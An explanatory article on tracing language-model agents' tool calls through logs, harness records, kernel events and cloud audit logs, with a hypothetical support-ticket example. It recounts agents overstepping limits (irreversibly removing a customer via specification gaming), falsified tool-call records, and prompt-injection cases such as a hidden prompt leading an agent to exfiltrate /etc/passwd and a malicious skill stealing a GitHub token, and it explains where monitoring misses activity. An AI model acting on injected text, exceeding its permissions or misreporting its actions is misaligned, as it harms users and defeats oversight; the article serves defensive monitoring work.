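# Detecting tool use by language-model agents from logs and system records

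## How a model's output becomes a command or a system change

A language-model agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model's output can trigger tools, and their results return to the model as new input. The tools may search a database, edit files, run commands on a server or change the settings of a cloud account. Software, operating systems, networks and cloud services produce records of what they do, called telemetry. Detecting tool use means tracing a command or a changed setting back through these records to the model output that caused it.

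The connection between a model's output and a command or system change is often missing from the records because a model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". A second program, the harness, sends prompts to the model, reads the tool requests in its replies and carries them out.

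### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply. One turn can include many requests to the model and responses from it.

The harness begins by assembling a prompt. Into it go standing instructions, the user's message, a note of the current directory, and a list of tools with the arguments each one accepts. Codex's shell tool, for instance, accepts a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model then returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Anthropic's *Bash tool* has this example, from a reply to someone who wanted a list of Python files:

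```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01A09q90qw90lq917835lq9",
  "name": "bash",
  "input": { "command": "ls *.py" }
}
```

The harness takes the value of `command` and passes it to bash, a common shell (the program that interprets typed commands on Linux and similar systems). The shell receives this and nothing else:

```
ls *.py
```

The command prints two file names, `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`. The harness puts them in a result that repeats the `id` of the tool call, then sends the model a new request containing the whole conversation so far, ending with the result. Anthropic's interface doesn't retain the conversation between requests, and Codex also resends the history each time, so the requests get longer during the turn until the harness condenses the history to save space. The model reads the result and either calls another tool or finishes. One reply can contain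 several tool calls, and Bolin says one turn could include hundreds. When a command fails, the harness returns the error text to the model the same way, with a flag called `is_error` in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, and the model can try again.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange under other names, with a `call_id` linking each result to its call. This identifier could serve as a join key, a value that appears in two logs and lets an investigator match their entries. However, it passes only between the model and the harness and never reaches the shell, so the operating system's record of `ls` does not contain it. Anthropic advises developers to have the harness log every command before it runs and the output afterwards, together with the identifier. If a developer hasn't done this, the investigator has to match the model's calls to the operating system's records by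 other means. Some harnesses also emit spans, each of which records one timed operation and links it to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supply standard names for these, such as `execute_tool`.

The text can also change before the command runs. Bash expands the wildcard first, so the kernel, the core of the operating system, starts `ls` with the arguments `analysis.py process_data.py`, neither of which appears in the tool call.

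An instruction to an agent does not determine in advance what the records will contain. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring agents from outside their own code, gives the example of a request to find and fix a bug in a login module. The agent might read files, run a compiler and then run tests, or it might follow some other sequence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds that the same agent may produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice. A list of suspicious commands is therefore a poor description of an agent, whose loop is more regular than the commands it runs.

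### Three routes to an effect

The shortest route is a command on the machine where the harness runs. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts a program, and the program may start others. Anyone who can reconstruct this chain of parent and child processes, called the process lineage, can trace a compiler or a download back to the harness. The lineage's shape depends on how the developer wrote the harness. Anthropic's sample code keeps one bash process alive for the whole session and feeds every command into it, whereas Codex's shell tool spawns new processes. Zheng and colleagues follow the lineage by recording `fork` and `execve`, the Linux system calls that create a process and load a program into it. They record these calls with eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating-system kernel.

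An API call to a remote service takes effect on the service's computers. The harness sends a request over the network with a credential attached, and the service issues a refund, sends an email or adds a user. Some of these calls use privileged APIs, which are programming interfaces that can read secrets, grant access or change infrastructure. Process lineage ends at the network connection, so the investigator has to turn to the service's audit log, which records who requested which operation, when, and with what result. The log identifies the requester by the credential, so an agent that uses an employee's credential can appear as the employee.

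Some tools run on the model provider's servers, which leaves no local process to find on the customer's machines. Anthropic runs web search and code execution this way, among other tools, and one request from the customer can set off several searches or code runs before a reply comes back. OpenAI also offers hosted tools, for which its interface runs the loop of model and tool calls, but developers who define custom tools need their own harness.

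The slowest route is through a file or setting that takes effect later. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits, and somebody else may run that code next week. An agent can also add an entry to a scheduler or register a webhook, which is a web address that a service calls when an event occurs. Arranging for code to run again after the current session ends is called persistence. When a scheduled program starts, its parent process is the scheduler, no harness appears above it in the process tree, and there may be no model call for hours before or after.

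These routes differ in where and when they take effect, and a single tool can serve all of them. An agent can use bash to list a directory, call a cloud provider's API with `curl`, or edit the job schedule. Zheng and colleagues criticize monitoring built into agent frameworks for this reason, because it records the tool call but can miss what a shell command goes on to do. Operating-system monitoring records that later activity but not the reason for it.

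### A running example: ticket 4812

A hypothetical company rents out a reporting database and uses an agent to handle support tickets. The harness runs on a Linux server and holds a cloud credential named `support-agent`. A customer writes that a new office at the network address 203.0.113.40 cannot reach the database, and asks the company to check the connection regularly. The ticketing service delivers the message to the harness by webhook. This delivery is the inbound event, meaning the message, ticket, file or webhook delivery that starts an agent's run.

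| Time | What happens | Where the effect lands |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:00 | The webhook delivers ticket 4812; the harness sends its text to the model | None yet |
| 09:14:06 | At the model's request, the harness runs `grep 203.0.113.40 /var/log/gateway.log` and finds refused connections | The server |
| 09:14:19 | The harness asks the cloud provider to open port 5432 to that address; the provider rejects the request because it names a firewall group that does not exist | None |
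| 09:14:31 | The model corrects the name, the harness asks again, and the provider adds the rule | The cloud account |
| 09:14:48 | The harness runs a command that writes a script, `check_4812.sh`, and adds an hourly entry for it to cron, the Linux scheduler | The server, later |
| 10:00:00 | cron runs the script, with no model call | The server |

The harness sent the model five requests, one before each of the four tool calls and one for the closing reply to the customer. The fan-out of an inbound event is the number and spread of actions that follow from it. Here, one event led to four tool calls across a server and a cloud account in under a minute. A retry loop is a run of attempts in which each follows the failure of the last. The rejected firewall request and its correction form a very short retry loop.

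### Cause and authorisation

If someone at the company later notices the firewall rule, they may ask whether a model's output caused the change, and whether the change was authorised and did harm. These two questions need different evidence. The answer to the first is a link, meaning a claim that a particular model response caused a particular action. The evidence for a link is timing, lineage, identifiers and matching text. The answer to the second depends on what the company allows its agent to do, who really sent the ticket, and what happened through the open port.

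Suppose the company permits the agent to open this port only to addresses that a customer has registered. The model caused the change whether or not 203.0.113.40 is registered, but the company authorised the change only if it is. The shell command, the API request and the cron entry could be identical in both cases. An engineer who opened the port by hand to the unregistered address would have made the same unauthorised change with no model involved.

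In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is responsible for the country's cyber security advice, publicised an incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not undo it, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. ASD (2026) links the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

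An outsider can deliberately produce the same pair of answers through prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden words telling a recruiter's system to approve it for interview. This can work because a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from everything in the prompt, and nothing inside it separates the developer's instructions from the applicant's CV. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

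Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack on a coding agent. They told it to download and build a C program whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts, and sent it to a collection server, using a command that the hidden prompt had presented as a build step. The user had authorised only the build, but the harness executed the agent's tool calls as usual. If the agent had followed a hidden request in ticket 4812 for a second open address, the harness would have executed the resulting tool calls in the same way.

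Codex can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. The user's approval affects whether the action was authorised, but the model still wrote the command. A harness also does things that no model requested. For example, Anthropic's sample code follows each command with its own `echo`, which prints a marker showing where the output ends. If a process descends from the harness, that is good evidence that an agent was at work, but it is not enough to link the process to a particular model response.

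When an alert fires on something like a shell reading a password file, security staff first need to know whether a person, an ordinary script or an agent caused it, because that determines whom to ask and what to shut off. Coding agents can trigger such alerts during legitimate work, so identifying an agent as the cause does not show whether the activity is a threat.

The problem is less urgent for people who own agents, but they still need to know which agents they have and what those agents can reach. In its July guidance, ASD (2026) asks organisations to keep agents' activities visible during a task and to log actions and outcomes. An inventory based on purchase records would include the support agent but could easily miss the hourly script that the agent left in cron.

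Investigators reconstructing an incident most need to know the order and origin of events. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, named "accountability gaps" among the risks of agents when it released joint guidance with five US and foreign partner agencies. That guidance, ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), has a section on accountability. ASD explains that information flows back and forth between AI and conventional systems, which makes it hard to isolate the risks that come from the AI. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use and API calls. In the case of ticket 4812, an investigator who has only the firewall rule and the cron entry may be able to show that the agent made both, but needs the text of the ticket to find out whether a customer or an attacker asked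 for them.

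## What each kind of log records of a tool call

At 09:14:31 in the ticket 4812 example, the harness opened a database port at the model's request. This one tool call can leave entries in four places: the model traffic, the harness's own log, the operating system's event records and the cloud provider's audit log. With invented identifiers, the entries might look like this:

```
MODEL TRAFFIC  09:14:30.8  session s-4812  response r-3  tool call t-3
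               open_port  group=reports-db  port=5432  from=203.0.113.40

HARNESS        09:14:31.0  session s-4812  tool call t-3
               open_port  succeeded after 0.6 s

KERNEL         09:14:31.1  process 2217 (harness)
               connects to 198.51.100.7, port 443

AUDIT LOG      09:14:31.3  credential support-agent  request q-91
               add firewall rule  group=reports-db  port=5432
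               from=203.0.113.40  success
```

The model traffic and the harness log share the identifier `t-3`, so they are easy to match. The audit log has no such identifier, so an investigator has to infer the match from the credential, the half-second gap, and the matching group, port and address. The kernel entry adds little, because the harness encrypts what it sends and the entry shows only where the connection went. For the `grep` command at 09:14:06, however, the kernel's records could include the program, its arguments and its parent process, while the cloud provider would have no entry.

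### The four sources

Many companies route their model traffic through a gateway, a server between their applications and the model providers. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one such product, which is in public preview. The gateway writes a span for every model call that passes through it, with the caller's software version and session. It does the same for tool calls that a harness makes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that other programs provide. For these tool calls, it also logs the caller's identity and whether the call completed, failed or broke a policy.

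Storing full prompts and responses is optional. A company that stores them will find the same tool call several times, because the harness resends the conversation with each request. Call `t-3` appears in the model's third response and again, with its result, in the fourth and fifth requests.

A gateway has no record of work that doesn't pass through it. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, lists planning, retrieval and tools inside the application among the things a gateway can miss. Model calls can bypass it too. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, who work for the monitoring company Datadog, report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that the company found agents and other applications sending requests straight to providers such as OpenAI.

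Providers hold records of model traffic, and some customers can now get them. Anthropic launched a public beta in October 2026 that exports traces from its Messages API, managed agents and software development kits to the customer's own monitoring tools, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). Even a complete record of model traffic shows only that the model requested a tool call. The user may have refused permission, and the result in the next request is only what the harness reported.

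The harness handles both the tool call and the process or API request that the call starts, so it can log the tool-call ID beside the process ID, or beside the request ID that a cloud service returns. Such an entry would link the tool call to the matching record in the operating system's or cloud service's log, but it exists only if a developer programmed the harness to write it. The harness also has the record of any approval it requested. After passing a command to the shell, it may log only the output.

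Operating-system events record what the command did, including the processes it started, the files it opened and the connections it made. They do not record why, so AgentSight, a monitor by Zheng and colleagues, links them to model traffic. Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, an account of how that software company records its own developers' agents, claims that security software on a laptop cannot tell an agent's commands from the developer's, because both run under the developer's account in processes the developer launched. This is too strong as a general rule, since process lineage can separate a standalone harness from an ordinary terminal, but it is more plausible for a code editor with a built-in agent, where the developer's terminal and the agent's commands can descend from the same application.

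Audit logs have a similar problem when an agent uses an employee's credential. Levine and colleagues recommend recording three identities for each action: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service authenticated. In the support example, these are the ticketing service, the support agent, and the account `support-agent`, but the audit log contains only the account.

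| Source | What it captures | What it lacks | Join keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model traffic at a gateway or provider | Model, time, token counts, errors; prompts, replies and tool calls if someone switches content on | Calls that bypass it; proof that the harness ran anything; local effects | Response ID, tool-call ID, session ID, time |
| Harness records | Tool name, result, duration, approvals; arguments if switched on | What a command did after it started; later runs | Tool-call ID, session ID, trace and span IDs; process or service request number if the developer logs it |
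| Operating-system events | Processes, arguments, parent processes, files, connections | The prompt and the model's reply; the content of encrypted requests; effects on other computers | Process and parent numbers, machine, user, command text, time |
| Audit log of a cloud or other service | Credential, operation, target, time, result | The prompt; the person behind a shared credential; local commands | Credential, the service's request number, resource names, time |

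### The OpenTelemetry conventions

A company that runs agents from several vendors will have several formats of harness log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises telemetry, publishes a common vocabulary for them. Spans that share a trace identifier form a tree, or trace. An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent, and below it sit `chat` spans for model calls and `execute_tool` spans for tool calls. The run for ticket 4812 could look like this:

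```
invoke_agent support
├── chat
├── execute_tool bash
├── chat
├── execute_tool open_port     error.type = group_not_found
├── chat
├── execute_tool open_port
├── chat
├── execute_tool bash
└── chat
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a tool span to include `error.type` if the operation ended in an error. The value is a class of error, such as `timeout` or `500`, and should come from a limited set so that people can group and count failures. Here it marks the first firewall request as failed.

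Log records can be joined mainly through four identifiers. `gen_ai.conversation.id` identifies a whole session or thread, `gen_ai.agent.id` the agent, `gen_ai.response.id` one model response and `gen_ai.tool.call.id` one tool call. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should record the conversation identifier when it is readily available. A developer whose harness manages its own history may have to add it manually.

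By default, neither the tool span nor the model-call span records which response contained the request for `t-3`. A tool span's standard attributes include the tool-call identifier but no response identifier. A model-call span can include the response identifier, but the tool-call identifier is in the output messages, which the software omits unless someone turns on content recording. The order of the spans usually shows which response made the request, because an agent normally waits for its tools before it calls the model again. Order is weaker evidence when several agents work in parallel within one trace.

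Tool arguments and results are also not recorded by default. In the trace above, the two `execute_tool bash` spans differ only in their times and identifiers, even though one command was a harmless search through a log file and the other installed an hourly job. Finding persistence in these traces requires turning on argument recording or getting the commands from another source.

OpenTelemetry marked the conventions "Development" in spring 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers of the old pages to a separate repository. Wang dates the move to June and found no official release in the new repository on 21 August. Fngi's (2026) Chinese-language post *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, part of a series on monitoring agents, still described the conventions as in development or experimental on 8 October.

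The field names a detector relies on can change. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a database vendor, reports that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Older instrumentation (the code that produces the spans) keeps using the old names unless someone opts in to the new ones, so two harnesses in one company may use different names for the same thing. Fngi warns that a dashboard filtering on one name can silently lose data after an update. A detection rule would fail the same way, with fewer alerts and no error message. Greptime considers the core concepts settled enough to build on. Wang also favours adoption, but advises teams to stay on one version and test what their software emits, which seems safer for anything that raises alerts.

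To produce spans, someone has to find the right places to instrument in each agent framework, map its operations to the standard names, test the output and keep the instrumentation working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes the engineering time as substantial. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

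### Hooks

A hook lets an outside program receive events from the harness as they happen. At a set point in the loop, such as just before a shell command, the harness starts the program and passes it a description of the event. For some events the harness waits for the program's response, so a hook can also block an action.

Elastic built its recorder on the hooks in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor runs a script of about 280 lines when a session starts or ends, before and after shell commands and MCP calls, before the agent reads a file, and after it edits one. The script also runs when the agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of the work. Each run adds a line to a log file, listing the user, machine, model, session identifier, event name, tool, and any command or file path. The line also includes Cursor's original description of the event, in case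 an update adds new fields. Elastic's monitoring software then sends the line to a central database.

The script first answers "allow" to every event that Cursor is waiting on, and only then writes to its log. If the disk is full or the script has a bug, Elastic loses a log entry but the developer isn't held up. However, the script can fail without anyone noticing. Cursor splits the script's path at spaces, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never ran. Cursor also reads its hook settings only at startup, and during the rollout Elastic's deployment tools reported success on every machine while no events arrived. Elastic fixed this by prompting people to restart the editor.

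In the first two months after the May 2026 rollout, Elastic logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. The number of tool calls must be lower than the post's title suggests, because a single shell command can produce one event before it runs, another afterwards and a third recording that the tool succeeded. File reads outnumbered shell commands by roughly four to one, so a detector that monitored only the shell would miss most of this activity. Elastic also found more than 300 MCP servers in use, 86% of them used by only one or two people. Its earlier list included only the servers that employees remembered to report.

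The session identifier links one agent's entries, but the fields that Elastic extracts for searching do not include a process ID. An analyst therefore has to match an entry to an operating-system record by comparing the machine, user, command text and time. The entry logged before a shell command does not prove that the command ran, which is why the later event matters.

Developers with administrator rights can remove the hooks. If a machine stays active but stops sending events, Elastic treats that as a warning sign. It also recommends comparing the logs with a separate inventory of installed agents. Hooks that Elastic distributes through its company Cursor account do not reach someone who logs in with a personal account.

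Prempti applies security rules at the same point in the loop. It is an experimental project from the developers of Falco, an open-source tool that checks server activity against written rules. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Falco, a hook fires before each tool call and a small program passes the event to Falco, which compares it with the rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". The rules can refer to the tool's name, its command, the file path and the agent's working directory. One default rule denies any command that pipes text into a shell, as in `curl … | bash`. A monitoring mode logs the results without blocking anything. Correlation identifiers connect an event's entries across the logs.

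Prempti works from the tool call as the agent declares it. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`, but no information about what `./main` does. CNCF recommends Falco's kernel monitoring for tracking the program's behavior. The same limit applies to Elastic's recorder, because a hook reports only the events and details that the harness's vendor chose to expose.

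### Recording the whole session

Datadog's application logs sometimes captured an agent's final API call without the prompt, retrieved document or tool result that led to it. Levine and colleagues say the company began recording entire sessions for this reason. A full-session record for ticket 4812 would include the customer's message.

Even a full log of model traffic can omit actions taken by the harness, as a test by Datadog's security researchers shows. They reproduced a publicly released malicious skill, a package of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The skill contained commands that the harness ran while preparing the text for the model. One command fetched the user's GitHub access token, and the skill sent it to the attacker. The model then read the prepared skill and refused to follow it, but the token had already been stolen. A log of prompts and replies would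 make the refusal look successful. An investigator who assumed that every harness action began with a tool call would also misidentify the cause, because the harness caused the theft without any output from the model.

Datadog also built detections that need a record of the whole session. One looks for a prompt that seems to be an attempt to extract data, followed in the same session by tool output containing credentials or certain personal details. Levine and colleagues say that a match gives responders something to investigate but does not prove that data left the company. To prove that, responders need a later record of the data going out. Datadog sells the monitoring product, and the article gives no figures on how often the longer record changed an investigation. The argument for recording the session is based on cases like the skill, where the missing steps are obvious.

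AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a schema for such a record. Their Python package wraps an agent's public methods at runtime, so the developer does not have to rewrite the agent. It produces log entries of three types, which the paper calls surfaces:

- Operational entries cover method calls, with a summary of the arguments, the duration, and the result or error. Each call produces a start event and then a completion or error event.
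- Cognitive entries cover the exchange with the model: prompts, replies, and any plan or reasoning that the package can extract from the text.
- Contextual entries cover requests to the outside world, such as web APIs, databases and file systems.

The paper writes this as L(S:E:C) → R, where the logging function L turns a surface S, an event E and its context C into a structured record R. In practice, the useful part is the set of fields that every entry has, which are its own identifier, the surface type, a trace identifier, a span identifier and a precise time. For ticket 4812, the entries for the model's reply, the method that ran the tool and the web request to the cloud provider could all have the same trace identifier. The contextual entry would include the request's address and status, which would help an investigator narrow the search for the matching line in the audit log.

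AlSayyad and colleagues argue that kernel-level tools such as AgentSight do little to connect what an agent infers with what the system executes. Their own method can miss some of what the system executes, because it captures outside requests by modifying common Python libraries inside the agent's process. If the agent runs `curl` in a shell, the request comes from a separate program that those modifications do not reach. The model's written plan is also just output, and may not explain why the model made a particular call. The paper does not report measurements of the package's overhead or of how often its links are correct.

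### Why the identifiers stop at the harness

The shell never receives the tool-call identifier, and remote services normally don't either. For example, a cloud provider's API for firewall rules takes a group, a port, an address and a credential, and logs the request under its own request number. The API has no standard field for the caller's tool-call identifier.

Developers can link the logs by passing an identifier from one program to the next. A harness could put the session number in an environment variable, which child processes normally inherit, or add it to the headers of a web request. This works only if every program in between passes the identifier on and the final log records it. Greptime describes how the agent and the MCP server used to produce separate traces with nothing to connect them. Under OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions, the client sends its trace identifier with the call,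 so the server's span appears beneath the client's. If the server then calls a cloud service that doesn't log the identifier, the identifier can't link that service's log to the trace.

Gateway and harness records are easier to combine. Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* explains how to send Claude Code's spans to the table that holds the gateway's records. An analyst can then ask, for instance, which shell command took up most of an expensive session. The gateway accepts the harness's spans only after someone changes a setting, and Claude Code also needs several settings.

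Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to infer the link. Levine and colleagues advise combining the trace with identity records and cloud audit logs when an action leaves the application. The inference is more convincing when the shared values are distinctive. If a rule opens port 5432 to 203.0.113.40 half a second after a tool call with the same values, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. An `ls` command on a busy server, however, could belong to any of several sessions.

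An entry can be false even if it has a shared identifier. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found small-scale falsification of tool-call records when they examined the July intrusion at Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A harness's account therefore needs independent corroboration. Kernel events and audit logs can provide it if the agent cannot alter them. Elastic's log file offers weaker corroboration because on macOS the user can write to it until the monitoring software has sent its contents to the server.

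### The cost of recording prompts and arguments

The missing content would answer many of the questions above. In David C's article, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests logging the model's full input and output. OpenTelemetry records neither by default because of storage cost, regulation, and the need to restrict operational data and user data to different groups of people.

Storage grows faster than the number of requests because the harness resends the history each time. If the first request contains *s* tokens and each later one adds *k* more, then *n* requests contain *ns* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 500 more each time, the five requests for ticket 4812 total 15,000 tokens, although the last request includes all the earlier content in only 4,000. After a hundred requests, the log holds 2.7 million tokens, about 52 times the length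 of the final request. Condensing the history or storing only the new messages lowers the total.

Requests have also grown longer, with tokens per request more than doubling in a year at Datadog's median customer. Standing instructions made up 69% of all input tokens in the traces Datadog analysed. Storing each version of those instructions once and referring to it afterwards would avoid much of the repetition in a log.

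OpenTelemetry suggests putting content directly on spans where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example in a test environment. For production systems with more data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with a reference on the span, so that the content can have its own access rules. Security investigators can lose evidence when software shortens long messages, which may remove the command they need, or when tracing systems keep only a sample of traces. OpenTelemetry's design accounts for sampling, since an upload program can receive the content whether or not the system keeps the trace.

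Prompts and tool results can contain passwords, access keys and customers' personal details. Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal information in both the prompts and the replies of Datadog's agents. Masking everything is not always possible, because an agent may need to pass a real credential to an authorised tool, but the log does not need to contain the real value.

Elastic records no prompts, replies or file contents, and it told employees so before the rollout. It also deletes local files after 30 days and hides the central records from most of its security staff, because those records show in detail how individual engineers work. This is a sensible compromise for a company-wide system, but the command lines it logs can still contain sensitive data. If a developer's agent puts an access token in a `curl` command, the token will appear in the log. An investigator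 reading that entry still won't know what the agent had read just before it ran the command.

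## Matching a model's response to the shell commands that follow

When the logs have no shared identifier, an investigator can match a model's response to a command on the same machine by recording both and comparing them. AgentSight, a Linux monitor that Zheng and colleagues described in August 2025, does this automatically.

### Recording the traffic and the processes

One of AgentSight's two eBPF programs attaches to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. A harness passes the readable text of a request to `SSL_write` for encryption, and `SSL_read` returns the decrypted reply. AgentSight copies the text at these two points, so it can record prompts and replies without breaking the encryption or sending the traffic through a gateway. Providers often stream a reply in small pieces, which AgentSight has to reassemble. A harness that uses a different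 encryption library needs a probe in a different place.

The other program records processes as they start, the files they open and the connections they make. A busy server produces many of these events, most of them unrelated to the agent, so the program filters them inside the kernel. It tracks the agent's process and every process descended from it, and passes on only their events. Outside the kernel, AgentSight adds details such as the full path of an open file, then tries to link the events to the model's replies.

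Here is how the first command for ticket 4812 might look to a monitor that had no filter, with invented times and process numbers:

```
MODEL REPLY  09:14:05.90  response r-1  tool call t-1
             grep 203.0.113.40 /var/log/gateway.log

KERNEL
09:14:05.94  process 2230  parent 2217 (harness)
             df /var
09:14:06.02  process 2231  parent 2217 (harness)
             bash -c "grep 203.0.113.40 /var/log/gateway.log"
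09:14:06.03  process 2231  parent 2217 (harness)
             grep 203.0.113.40 /var/log/gateway.log
09:14:06.10  process 2232  parent 981 (backup)
             gzip /var/log/gateway.log.1
```

Process 2231 appears twice because bash replaced itself with `grep`. All four entries come within a quarter of a second of the reply, so matching by time alone would link them all to it. Lineage rules out `gzip`, which a backup program started. The harness started `df`, but only because its developer had programmed it to check the disk before each command. The only sign that `df /var` didn't come from the model is that nothing in the reply matches it.

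AgentSight links a model's response to later shell commands by process lineage, closeness in time and matching arguments. Zheng and colleagues write that these signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". This claim is too strong, because each signal fails in ordinary conditions and the paper gives no rule for weighing them when they conflict.

### Process lineage

Lineage is most useful when a command does things that aren't in the model's reply. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a helper script. The script reads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and uploads them. The agent's log records the one command that ran the script, but not the files the script read or the hosts it contacted. A monitor that follows child processes can connect this activity to the agent, since everything the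 script starts descends from the harness.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably lineage keeps one agent's events apart from another's. They ran each agent session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own process numbering and files. Each container also had its own copy of `strace`, a Linux tool that records the system calls of a process and its children. They ran three sessions at once, ten times, and searched each log for tags that belonged to another session. They found none in 8,240 events.

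The design almost guarantees this result, because no process outside a container can descend from the process that `strace` started with, and each copy of `strace` writes to its own file. The test checked only for foreign events in a log and did not measure how many events were missing. King and colleagues exclude three kinds of agent from the claim: those launched directly on a shared machine without a wrapper, those already running when the recorder starts, and those built into code editors or other desktop applications. The Cursor agents in Elastic's rollout belong to the last group.

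Their result also concerns whole sessions. A session in their collection produced about 3,500 events on average, and lineage assigns these to the session without dividing them among the model's responses. Whether lineage can divide them more finely depends on the harness. Codex runs each command in a separate process, so everything on one branch of the process tree belongs to one tool call. Anthropic's harness runs commands in a single long-lived bash process, so they all have the same parent and lineage cannot show which response each came from. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a sub-agent may even share a process with the agent that started it.

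Process lineage fails completely when an unrelated process does the work later. AgentSight's filter discards everything outside the agent's process tree, including the hourly script that cron runs for ticket 4812. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to close this gap.

### Closeness in time

A harness usually runs a tool call soon after the model's response arrives. AgentSight therefore looks for actions in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after each response.

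Timing can help match a command to a response when the other signals are ambiguous. Suppose an agent runs a project's tests, edits a file and runs the tests again, all through one long-lived bash process. The two `pytest` processes have the same parent and the same arguments, but each starts after a different response.

Delays make timing an unreliable way to match commands to responses. If Codex asks the user to approve a command and the user takes 20 seconds to answer, the command starts long after the time window has closed. A reply with several tool calls can cause a similar delay. If the harness runs the calls in order and the first is a one-minute compilation, the next process starts a minute late.

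Responses with several tool calls can be common. *IdeaTrail* (2026) covers a collection of research agents' runs in which responses that used tools contained 3.27 calls on average, and one contained 13. Those agents mostly read files and searched the web, so the figures may not hold for agents that use a shell. If a harness runs a response's calls in parallel, all the processes start in the same time window. An investigator can still link them to the response but can't use timing to tell which call started which process. Tool-call identifiers may not resolve this either. In 723 runs in the same collection, an identifier appeared more than once, in one case 36 times, so a program that treated identifiers as unique within a run could attach results to the wrong calls.

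A longer window would catch more of the late commands, but it would also let in more unrelated events. The size of the problem is easy to estimate. If unrelated events arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per second, the chance that at least one falls in a window of *w* seconds is

1 − e^(−*rw*).

| Unrelated events per second | 0.1-second window | 0.5-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 10% |
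| 2 | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 86% | over 99% |

These rates are hypothetical. Real events also arrive in bursts. A compiler may start dozens of processes in a second and then none for a minute, so a coincidence is almost certain at some moments and unlikely at others.

The table gives the chance that an unrelated event is in the window, not the chance that a link is wrong. If the real command is there too, a monitor has at least two candidates and may pick the right one by its arguments. The risk is greater if the command never ran, perhaps because the user refused permission, since a single unrelated event in the window would then look like a unique match. The chance of exactly one such event is *rw* × e^(−*rw*), which at two events a second is 16% for the short window and 37% for the long one.

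AgentSight's process filter lowers *r* because it keeps only events from the agent's own process tree. Some unrelated events remain, since the harness does its own housekeeping and sub-agents may be working at the same time. A test web server that the agent started an hour earlier can also keep opening files and accepting connections for the rest of the session, and these events pass the filter because the server is in the agent's process tree.

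### Matching arguments

AgentSight also searches the arguments of later system calls for filenames, web addresses and commands from the model's reply. As with audit logs, a distinctive value such as `203.0.113.40` makes a much stronger match than a bare `ls`.

This signal depends on the text reaching the shell unchanged. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it does. The researchers replayed shell calls from developers' real sessions through the harness's usual launch method, but replaced the program that would have executed each command with one that only reported what it received.

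On Linux, when a harness passed a command to bash as an argument, in the form `bash -c "…"`, the command arrived as written every time. The tests covered 1,779 calls from four harnesses, 4,012 from nine developers and 161,214 Codex calls from outside contributors. A monitor can therefore compare the model's text with the arguments of the bash process before bash expands or rewrites anything. For the earlier request to list Python files, the kernel would record `bash -c "ls *.py"` as well as the expanded `ls` command.

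When a harness uses a long-lived shell, it sends each command to bash as input, so the command's full text never appears among a process's arguments. The monitor can record the programs that bash starts, but built-in commands such as `cd` don't start a program. If a built-in command writes to a file, the monitor may have only the filename to match.

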